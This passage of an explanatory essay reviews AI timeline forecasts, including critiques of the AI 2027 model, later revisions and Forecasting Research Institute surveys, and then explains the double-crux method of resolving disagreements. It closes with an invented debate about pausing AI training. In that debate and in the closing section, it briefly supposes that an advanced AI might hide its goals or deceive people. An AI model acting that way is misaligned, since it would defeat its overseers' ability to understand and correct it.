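Task length therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, with a median of 2035.

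titotal, a computational physicist, also found that the model treated the 10% figure as certain. Its authors had fitted a curve to a second set of test results, but the code never used it. The biggest difficulty was the shortage of data. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted METR's 11 measurements about equally well, yet one reached infinity by 2030 while the other reached only a few months. titotal drew six curves that someone could defend, with superhuman coders arriving in less than a year, in ten years or never, and endorsed none of them.

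Lifland, one of the model's main authors, accepted some of these criticisms but disagreed about method. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of the critique but argues that imperfect models are still useful. The infinite curve is still a serious flaw, because it means the forecast barely depends on how capable AI is today, so the model makes little use of its main evidence.

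### A longer forecast, then a shorter one

The group's replacement, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), has three stages:

1. AI automates programming. The model extends METR's trend until it reaches a level that the authors guess is high enough, allowing for slower growth in computing power and for AI's own help with research.
2. AI matches the best human researchers in "research taste", which means skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.
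3. AI improves itself without human researchers. Progress keeps accelerating if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, although extra computing power can also help.

The model is run many times with different inputs, some taken from data and many guessed. Kokotajlo remarked that some people might call it "inside-viewy", a term he dislikes, and said he didn't trust it much but trusted no other single method more.

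With Lifland's middle estimates, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The delay was just over three years when compared with a less aggressive version of the old model, which gave September 2028. The authors broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| AI gives researchers less help before it becomes a superhuman coder | 2 years |
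| Computing power and research staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power, which the old model ignored | 1 year |
| Other inputs, including slower measured progress than expected | 1 year |

Slower measured progress accounts for only about 0.6 of the five years. Most of the rest came from changes to the model and its assumptions. The old model left out how research gets harder as it advances, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would help in the meantime.

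New evidence played a larger part in the next revision. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New AI models had continued a fast trend in METR's tests, so Kokotajlo thought task length was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Because a new model had impressed him, he also cut the task length he considered sufficient from three years to one, a judgment that can't be derived from the test results.

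In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more forecasting methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. The forecast timelines became slightly shorter. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same answer. But he had chosen the inputs for each, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would be.

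### How to judge the revisions

Some newspapers presented the longer forecast as a retreat from a prediction of doom in 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that these newspapers had compared the old forecast's most likely year with the new one's median. The median can be much later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035.

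Forecasts made without a detailed model had moved much further. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. Revisions of a few years are therefore hardly a weakness specific to explicit models, and outsiders can at least check the reasoning behind a published model. titotal could find the infinite curve because the code was public.

Revisions would be more worrying if readers could predict their direction. If the dates always moved later, anyone could improve the forecast by adding a few years. These dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, as one might expect of forecasters responding to evidence, but two shifts are too few to show much. Some of the movement is also noise. In the comments on *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), another forecaster placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked more closely at his numbers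 and decided he was nearer to Lifland.

The December 2025 correction counts against the original model. Its replacement gives only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder will arrive before the old version's median date. Lifland had partly guarded against undiscovered mistakes by putting his own median at 2030, when the model's output was December 2028. He adjusted the new model's output too, but by less, because the group had tested that model more thoroughly. Forecasters can't get the size of this adjustment from the model, so they have to judge it partly from how earlier AI forecasts turned out.

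## How past forecasts about AI have fared

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. (A summary of the AI results that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute reverses these numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI catastrophe, so there must have been more than 80.) The organizers wanted to know whether people who disagreed about the risks facing humanity could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the near future well saw the distant future differently from others.

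### The 2022 tournament

From June to October, participants went through four stages:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
2. They discussed their forecasts in teams of only superforecasters or only experts.
3. The organizers merged these into mixed teams.
4. Each team read another team's summary of its arguments, and its members made their final forecasts.

Nobody could collect a prize for correctly forecasting extinction, so the organizers gave prizes for good written arguments. For forecasts beyond 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other superforecasters and experts will answer. The table gives the median final forecasts. The experts in it are only the roughly 30 AI specialists.

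| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | Experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 is a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' is a little under a fifth of theirs. Ratios of medians are only a rough guide, but these suggest that the groups disagreed mostly about whether an AI catastrophe would happen, and much less about how likely one would be to kill nearly everybody.

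Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 there would be AI that could cheaply replace human labor or transform the economy just as deeply. Among those who answered, the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median expert's rose from 2% to 6%. The gap shrank from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of it remained.

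Months of discussion changed few minds. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most stood by their forecasts. The groups did agree that AI should get the largest share of an extra $10,000 for avoiding existential risks.

### Who counted as an expert

Critics on both sides have attacked the choice of experts. About 42% of all the experts had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people prioritize existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. And 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on existential risk in the previous year, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Inviting AI researchers in a different way might well have produced a lower median.

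Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the experts knew too little about it. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and felt he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. But he met only a small fraction of the 169 participants, and the organizers say their sample included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories.

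Some participants also criticized the superforecasters. One recalled a teammate who said that humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Another saw people give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. A few careless answers don't change a median much, but they suggest that not everyone spent months thinking about the questions.

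The institute also showed participants a list of earlier estimates of AI risk, and four of the seven were exactly 5%. This may have pulled forecasts toward that figure. The way a question is presented can greatly change people's answers about extinction. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of rare events such as a lightning strike. Practiced forecasters' answers probably vary less, but this effect is still a reason not to take a figure like 0.0001% literally.

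Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict others' answers, offered a possible way to choose between superforecasters and experts. People with higher scores gave lower estimates of risk. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, who were only five people. But superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with each other. Their higher scores are therefore weak evidence that they know what AI will do.

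### The first 38 results

By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. The results for AI surprised both groups. The table shows the probability each group had given to the outcomes that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
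| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had also made a bet on this result. The systems failed the hardest problem that year, but several scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

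Each row favors the experts by a factor of between two and four. If the four results were independent, these factors would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. But all four results reflect rapid improvement in language models, so together they are probably only slightly stronger evidence than one result. The experts were also badly surprised, since they gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 25%.

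Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The experts were closer on AI but further off on some green technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, but specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on hydrogen.

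Both groups were far more accurate than members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, which were to predict no change or to extend the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and that the rules do well on such questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but there was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat extending the trend.

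The organizers had hoped the near-term results would show whose long-term views to trust, but accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with estimates of risk by 2100. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest.

More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%. If it happens, the result will favor the experts by a factor of nine, but if it doesn't, the result will favor the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09, because both groups thought it unlikely.

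### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey that it plans to run through 2028. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include 68 economists and 76 people from industry, 20 of whom work for leading AI companies, so it is harder to complain that the organizers picked experts who were already worried.

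Economists, computer scientists, policy specialists and people in industry gave similar forecasts in the first three surveys. Of the institute's 408 comparisons between these professions, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Forecasts varied widely within each profession, so the common account of skeptical economists and excited engineers explains little of the disagreement.

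The institute misreported one early result, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened. An expert might see a 60% chance of progress so fast that everyone would choose "rapid", and a 40% chance that nobody would. That expert could reasonably answer either 60%, the average share they expect, or 100%, the most likely share. Nobody can therefore tell from the answers how probable the experts thought rapid progress was. titotal, who had criticized the timelines model of *AI 2027*, helped persuade the institute to correct its wording.

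The scenarios were also controversial. Even in the "slow" scenario, AI did about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and panelists who expected less could only choose "slow". A co-author of the report replied that panelists were asked to pick the closest match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

A later survey, from April and May 2026, asked more directly about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defined it as an AI product that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts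 and 2047 for superforecasters.

These dates are easy to misread because they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Experts gave a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it happens this century. Multiplying by 80% lowers those chances to 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

The superforecasters' date is now slightly earlier than the experts'. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters were more skeptical of fast progress than the experts. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they raised their forecasts of AI's impact on society by more than the experts did. Their caution in 2022 therefore didn't come from a fixed feature of how they forecast.

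### How long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability, is the easiest part of this record to compare with a trend line. When the 2026 survey opened on April 20, the best time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. About four-fifths of the growth that both groups expected by the end of the year had happened in less than three weeks.

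Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. The panelists' forecast was therefore close to METR's first estimate of the trend, published in March 2025, but progress had sped up since then. Doubling every 5.5 months, as Kokotajlo assumed until early 2026, would give 4.3 hours by the same date, and doubling every four months, as he assumed afterwards, would give 6.4 hours. Extending a trend still requires choosing which part of the past to extend, which is another case of the reference class problem.

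The experts underestimated progress by more on a test of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey in which the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33% of the problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is a little less dramatic than it looks, because the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. A commenter pointed out that earlier systems had already solved three between them.

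### Two Millennium Prize problems

In 2025 the panel also forecast whether AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven mathematical problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave a 60% chance. A quarter of the experts said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less.

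It happened within about a year. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the agents showed the equations allow part of a fluid to speed up without limit. The agents took 88 hours and relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

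Then, on November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search himself and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

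A forecast of 60% is consistent with the event happening, and it earns a Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.49 for a forecast of 30%. The surprise is how early the event happened. If an expert thought it equally likely each year until it happened, a 60% chance over roughly 15 years would mean about 6% in the first year. The figure would be at least 10% for the more confident quarter of experts and no more than about 2% for the more doubtful quarter. Anyone who expected AI to improve steadily would have given the early years even lower chances, so even most of the optimists must have been surprised.

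Mathematics may be unusually favorable to AI, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct and AI can practice using the checker. Most jobs have no such test. The two proofs are good evidence that the panel was too cautious about mathematics, but weaker evidence that it is too cautious about AGI as the institute defined it.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

If experts and superforecasters keep underestimating AI, people who expect dramatic progress might be more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covered 421 people who made forecasts for 2025, most of whom were already concerned about AI. Half of them expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

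The forecasters did well at predicting AI systems' scores on tests of ability. Their median forecast for the best score on a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. Their forecasts were slightly too high on one programming test and 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills. They did worse at predicting revenue and public opinion. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

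These forecasters' record isn't directly comparable with that of the 2022 tournament, because they forecast only one year ahead and had already seen ChatGPT. Among them, people who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected them later. Someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still think the tests are a poor measure of how close AI is to replacing people, so accurate forecasts of test scores don't establish when that will happen.

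Forecasters would have underestimated AI revenue even if they had extended past trends from the correct starting figure. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, as it had before, but even tripling that figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Prominent public predictions, by contrast, have tended to overestimate AI. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of those about 2025 did so, though it adds that people who expect little to happen rarely make notable predictions.

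### The record and the two views

The superforecasters and experts in the tournament differed in what they knew about AI, whom they talked to and how much they already worried about extinction. They may also have differed in how much they relied on the outside view or the inside view, but neither group was limited to one, since experts can look up base rates and superforecasters build causal models. We can't tell from the scores which of these differences mattered.

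McCluskey's account is more informative because it describes how people reasoned. He says many superforecasters thought that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment with AI before. Others recalled technologies such as the internet, which had done less for economic growth than people predicted. This was an outside view in the strict sense, and it failed as a guide to the next three years of AI progress. In mid-2022, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who knew the field well, forecast results on two of the same tests a year ahead, and both results fell comfortably within his expected range. These are only two results from one person, but they fit the idea that knowledge of the subject helped.

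The outside view has not done badly overall, though. The simple rules that matched or beat individual forecasters use only past data. One reference class, past excitement about AI, did fail, but using it required someone to decide that the new systems belonged in it. A record of test scores leaves less room for that kind of judgment.

These results are only weak evidence about forecasts that run to 2100. A rule that always predicts no change would be right about human extinction every time until extinction happened. Skeptics can also admit they were wrong about the speed of AI progress without becoming very worried. When the superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, they still put the chance of extinction at 1%.

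The people in the tournament who were most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. The organizers suggest that people look more freely for confirmation of their beliefs when their forecasts won't soon be tested. But the difference between near and distant forecasts fits equally well with an honest belief that the danger comes from machines that don't exist yet.

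Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and wondered whether he had to lower it because of the tournament. He called this a choice between the inside and outside views, though the question was whether to defer to others. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, still several times the experts' figure. He might have lowered it further if he had not read McCluskey's description of the arguments, which he thought were no better than those he had already rejected.

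McCluskey thought those arguments had suffered from the tournament's design, which spread people's attention over 59 questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. One person he talked to doubted that AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. The man probably had similar doubts that they didn't discuss. In 2023 the institute gave a smaller group much more time on AI alone.

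## The double-crux method

Double crux is a method meant to find the few questions that McCluskey wanted people to argue about. It comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Duncan Sabien, who taught there, explained the method in a January 2017 essay on LessWrong. A later handbook chapter, Sabien's *Double Crux*, covers much of the same material.

The double-crux method responds to a problem with ordinary arguments. People who want to win have a reason to hide the belief that the rest of their case depends on, and may mention it only among less important points. Their opponents have to guess which point to challenge, and can spend ten minutes proving something that wouldn't change anyone's mind. But people know their own reasons better than their opponents do, so if both care more about getting the right answer than about winning, each can save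 the other person work by saying what would change their mind.

### What counts as a crux

Suppose two people disagree about a claim, *A*. Another claim, *B*, is a crux for the person who believes *A* if learning that *B* is false would make them give up *A*. It is a crux for the person who rejects *A* if learning that *B* is true would make them accept *A*. *B* is a double crux if it is a crux for both people and they disagree about whether it is true. People also use "crux" for the question of whether *B* is true.

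Two people who have found a double crux agree that *A* is true if and only if *B* is. The two claims are equivalent only for these two people, given everything else they believe, and *B* may be much easier to check. This answers one reader of the essay, who asked how *B* could explain anything if it was equivalent to *A*.

A commenter on Sabien's chapter pointed out that *A* technically meets the definition of a crux for itself, and that anyone can make an artificial crux by joining most of their reasons into one long claim. A useful crux therefore has to be simpler than the original claim, and preferably closer to something people can observe.

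People can change their minds without crossing 50%, for example by going from 90% to 60% confidence. A claim can therefore be more or less of a crux, and researchers have since found ways to measure the degree.

A strong argument isn't necessarily a crux. One of CFAR's teachers described a person who accepts all the evidence about the damage from global warming, but doesn't think it is important to cut emissions because they expect things to get so bad that only geoengineering will help. Even strong new evidence of damage won't change this person's mind. Learning that cutting emissions could make geoengineering unnecessary might.

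A crux is distinct from the evidence that helps to answer it. In one conversation about open borders, the double crux was whether opening borders would greatly increase immigration. The pair resolved it using published statistics and a rough calculation as evidence.

A double crux also differs from a compromise, because the person who turns out to be wrong about the crux should change sides. If one person wants a two-year pause in AI training and the other wants none, they could compromise on one year without either of them learning anything.

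### The procedure

The handbook's procedure has five steps, of which the third is split here into two:

1. State the disagreement. The two people may hold opposite beliefs, or one may be 60% sure of something and the other 90% sure.
2. Make it concrete. Define the terms, replace vague words with numbers and pick a specific case. "Steve should have said hello to us when he got off the elevator yesterday" is easier to discuss than "Steve should be more sociable."
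3. Search for cruxes separately. Each person writes down what would change their own mind before hearing the other's ideas. Someone who can't say why they believe something can try describing what they expect to happen if they get their way.
4. Compare the lists, looking for a crux that appears on both and that the two people disagree about.
5. Check it. Each person imagines learning that they were wrong about the crux, and asks whether they would really change their mind about the original question. If they hesitate, they probably have another reason that they haven't mentioned.
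6. Repeat. The crux becomes the new disagreement, and the pair look for another crux beneath it until they reach something they can look up or test.

Making claims concrete can be enough to end a disagreement, or it can reveal one that nobody had noticed. Sabien retells Tetlock's story about Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to use the phrase "serious possibility" in a report, but he discovered that they meant probabilities ranging from 20% to 80%.

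The double-crux method has succeeded once the two people accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the original question, because they then know what they need to find out.

### What both people need

CFAR lists four preconditions:

- Humility. Both people can seriously consider that they might be the one who is wrong.
- Good faith. Each assumes that the other has real reasons, and that they might believe the same thing if they had had the same experiences.
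- Belief in a true answer. Both think that a well-defined question has one, even if nobody can find it. There is an exact number of grasshoppers alive on Earth right now, for example.
- Curiosity. Both want to know the truth, or at least to understand how the other person thinks.

Sabien defends assuming good faith with the example of a bag of marbles, 70% of them black and 30% white. If you guess black every time, you will be right 70% of the time. If you guess white at random for 30% of the marbles, you will be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Likewise, if most people are honest, you will misjudge the fewest by assuming everyone is, unless you have clear evidence against someone. This is reasonable advice for most conversations, but it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, when trusting a dishonest opponent can do much more harm than distrusting an honest one.

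The method is harder to use if only one person knows it. In a heated argument, a request to discuss someone's underlying reasons can sound like a trap. CFAR advises going first, by showing what would change your own mind, and asking what the other person can see that you can't.

*Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)*, by the LessWrong writer Raemon, adds a long list of skills that both people need, including noticing their own anger, letting the other person change their mind without losing face, and keeping track of small pieces of evidence as they add up. Raemon thinks the length of the list helps explain why double crux is so hard.

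### Sabien's example

In Sabien's main example, two people disagree about whether middle school students should wear uniforms. The supporter thinks uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. The opponent thinks this is "optimistic bullshit". They have found a double crux if each would switch sides after learning they were wrong about whether uniforms have this effect.

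Their crux is still vague, so they look for something measurable. The supporter says that uniforms would cut bullying in half, realizes on hearing it aloud that they don't quite believe this, and makes a weaker claim about overt bullying instead. Researchers couldn't directly test what students should wear, but they could test this claim by comparing schools before and after they introduce uniforms.

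The handbook version shows why people should check their cruxes. Someone supports a dress code because they think it reduces distraction and softens class divisions, then sees clear evidence that it does neither. They may drop the idea, or they may find that they still like dress codes, in which case they had another reason all along.

### An invented conversation about pausing AI

Maya wants AI companies to pause training, and Tom doesn't.

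"What would a pause stop?" Tom asks. "I use these models every day."

"You could keep using them," Maya says. "I mean that for two years, nobody trains a model with more computing power than the biggest one so far."

Tom dislikes this less than what he had imagined, but still opposes it. They each spend five minutes writing down what would change their minds, and both mention China.

"If China kept going, a pause would just put us behind," Tom says. "And it would keep going."

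"I think it would stop if inspectors could check both sides. If I thought it wouldn't, I'd give up on the idea. Is that our double crux?"

"Let me try it. China signs, and the inspections work." Tom thinks about it. "No, I'd still be against it. I think I bring up China because it's the argument people usually accept."

They cross out China, which is a crux for Maya but not for Tom.

"So what's the real problem?" Maya asks.

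"We'd wait two years and know no more about safety than we do now, because you can't study the dangers of models that nobody has built."

"I think we'd learn a lot. Nobody really understands the models we've already got."

"All right, suppose that after two years, researchers could reliably tell when a model was hiding its goals. I'd accept a pause for that, even if it delayed some new medicines."

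"And if I thought they'd be stuck without new models, I wouldn't want to pause now. I'd save the pause for when it would help."

This crux passes the check for both Maya and Tom. But the only direct way to find out what researchers would learn during a pause is to have one, so they look for something they can test now. They decide to list the ten safety methods that researchers used most in the past year and find out how many would also have worked on models two years older. Maya expects at least eight, and Tom expects no more than three.

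"If it's eight, will you support a pause?" Maya asks.

"Not right away. But I'd be much less sure that the research would stall."

So the count is evidence about their double crux, but it isn't itself a crux for Tom. Real conversations rarely go this smoothly, and even here the two still disagree about the pause. But they have avoided spending the evening on Chinese politics, which could never have changed Tom's mind.

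### The objection from many weak reasons

In *Contra double crux*, Lewis (2017) argues that most carefully considered beliefs don't have a crux. Lewis's views on whether God exists, or whether the UK should raise its top rate of income tax, rest on many considerations and would often hold up even without the most important one.

Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 128 that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, then learns of five independent reasons to worry, each doubling the odds. The odds rise to 32 to 128, or 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. The table shows how the probability changes if some of these reasons turn out to be worthless.

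| Reasons lost | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Any one | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| Any two | 1 to 16 | 5.9% |
| Any three | 1 to 32 | 3.0% |
| Any four | 1 to 64 | 1.5% |
| All five | 1 to 128 | 0.8% |

If a skeptic at 0.1% completely refutes one of the five reasons, the person they are debating will still be at 11%, so none of the five is a crux. Someone else might start from the same odds and reach the same 20% because of a single reason that multiplies the odds by 32. That reason is a crux, because without it they would be at 0.8%.

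A double crux is rarer still, because both people must have the same crux. For example, Lewis had a bet with the researcher Carl Shulman about whether Yudkowsky's research institute was doing good work. Losing would have changed Lewis's mind substantially, but Lewis thought Shulman might well keep a generally favorable view even after losing.

According to a commenter on Sabien's chapter, such mismatches may have a structural cause. If a belief requires several things to be true together, each of them is a crux for the person who holds it. But someone who rejects the belief may have several separate doubts, any one of which is enough, so none of them is a crux. For example, anyone convinced by Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI needs all six premises, whereas a skeptic who doubts four of them can concede one and still have three doubts left.

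Lewis goes further and suggests that finding a crux should worry you. Experts on a controversial question usually spread their confidence over many considerations, so if your belief depends on just one, you may be giving it too much weight. Two people who settle their double crux could then confidently agree on the wrong answer. This is a good warning about questions that experts have long studied. It applies less well to practical plans, since some do depend on one fact, as a plan to order pizza depends on whether the pizza place is open.

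Lewis prefers a looser procedure that good philosophers seem to follow. Each person offers the considerations that influence them most. They rank these by how likely they are to change their minds about each and how much that would matter, discuss them in that order, and move on when another looks more promising. They don't need a shared crux, and sometimes reading a book is more useful than continuing the discussion.

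### How the method's teachers replied

CFAR's original essay partly anticipated the objection. It tells people who can't find a single crux, but have something like "eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient", to say so and continue however seems best. The person with five weak reasons could do this. If they would support a pause only while they thought the risk was above 5%, they could say that they would still support it after losing any two reasons, but not any three. Their opponent would then know to challenge at least three.

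In his reply to Lewis, Sabien also argued that many beliefs only look as if they rest on a lot of reasons. He thinks one reason often far outweighs the others, which people have added afterward because a long list is more impressive.

Another teacher pointed out that many reasons can depend on one assumption that nobody has mentioned. You may have many reasons to think that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 meters per second squared, including textbooks and experiments you did at school. None of them would matter if you found out you were on the moon. Similarly, if the five reasons in the table all assume that AI systems will pursue goals of their own, they are not independent. Rejecting that assumption would lower the estimate from 20% to 0.8%, so it would be a crux after all.

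The same teacher agreed with much of Lewis's criticism. People often fail to find a double crux, but they can make progress with a crux that only one of them has. Most of the benefit comes from habits such as asking yourself what would change your mind.

The method's value depends heavily on how often double cruxes exist. Sabien told Lewis that he would value it highly if people could find a double crux in 40% to 70% of disagreements, and would lean toward dropping it at 10% to 25%. In a later discussion under the handbook chapter, one of the method's teachers guessed that a belief has a main crux about a third of the time. A commenter calculated that both people would then have one about 10% of the time, and that the two would match in perhaps 5% of disagreements. The teacher said that this sounded about right, and that CFAR had come to emphasize the "spirit of double crux" more than the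 literal procedure. Accepting the 5% estimate was a large concession, because it is well below the range in which Sabien leaned toward dropping the method.

It also strengthens another of Lewis's objections, that most of the benefit comes from the preconditions. Two humble, honest and curious people will probably have a good conversation whatever method they use. Sabien thought Lewis's alternative was about 85% the same as double crux, while Lewis put the overlap at 25%. If the method includes every good habit of discussion, it is hard to criticize it or to say what it adds.

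### Values, standards of evidence and unanswerable cruxes

Some disagreements come down to values. *Musings on Double Crux* reports that people practicing at local meetups sometimes found that they had very different intuitions about whether preventing suffering matters more than freedom. One commenter had twice tried to discuss a practical question and ended up arguing about how to add up different people's welfare. Another replied that finding such a disagreement is a success, because it stops people from wasting time on arguments that won't change anything. That is true, but finding the disagreement doesn't tell them what to do. Maya and Tom could agree on every fact about a pause and still disagree about how long a delay to new medicines is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk.

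People may also disagree about what counts as evidence. *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* suggests this may be why Hanson and Yudkowsky never resolved their dispute. If one person trusts long theoretical arguments and the other doesn't, they could try to make the reliability of such arguments their crux. But to check it, they would need a record of how similar arguments had turned out, and deciding which arguments count as similar is the reference class problem again.

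Other reasons are hard to put into words. An experienced engineer may distrust a design long before being able to say why. If a teacher presses for a crux, someone with reasons like these may make one up, and both may count the exercise as a success. The teacher who discussed the 5% figure found this plausible, but had tried to allow for it. People can also have reasons they would rather not state in public, which may partly explain why the method has so few public examples.

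Two people can also search their own beliefs for a crux when they should be consulting an outside source. One commenter on Sabien's chapter describes people with no medical training trying to find a crux about something like whether a surgeon was cutting correctly, when they would have learned more from a surgery textbook.

People who disagree about AI risk may not be able to look up the answer to their crux. For many, a crux is whether an AI far more capable than humans would deceive them, which nobody can test directly until such an AI exists. The next step in double crux is to look for a crux that is easier to check, but the further it is from the original question, the less likely its answer is to change their minds about that question.

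Dan, a CFAR staff member, thinks the method works best when people are about to act on the answer, when each is one of the other's best sources of information, and when neither has worked out their reasoning in detail. Examples include two founders deciding whether to focus on improving their product, and housemates deciding whether to have music at a dinner party. Researchers who have argued about AI risk for years are a harder case, since they have usually worked out their reasoning.

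### The evidence that it works

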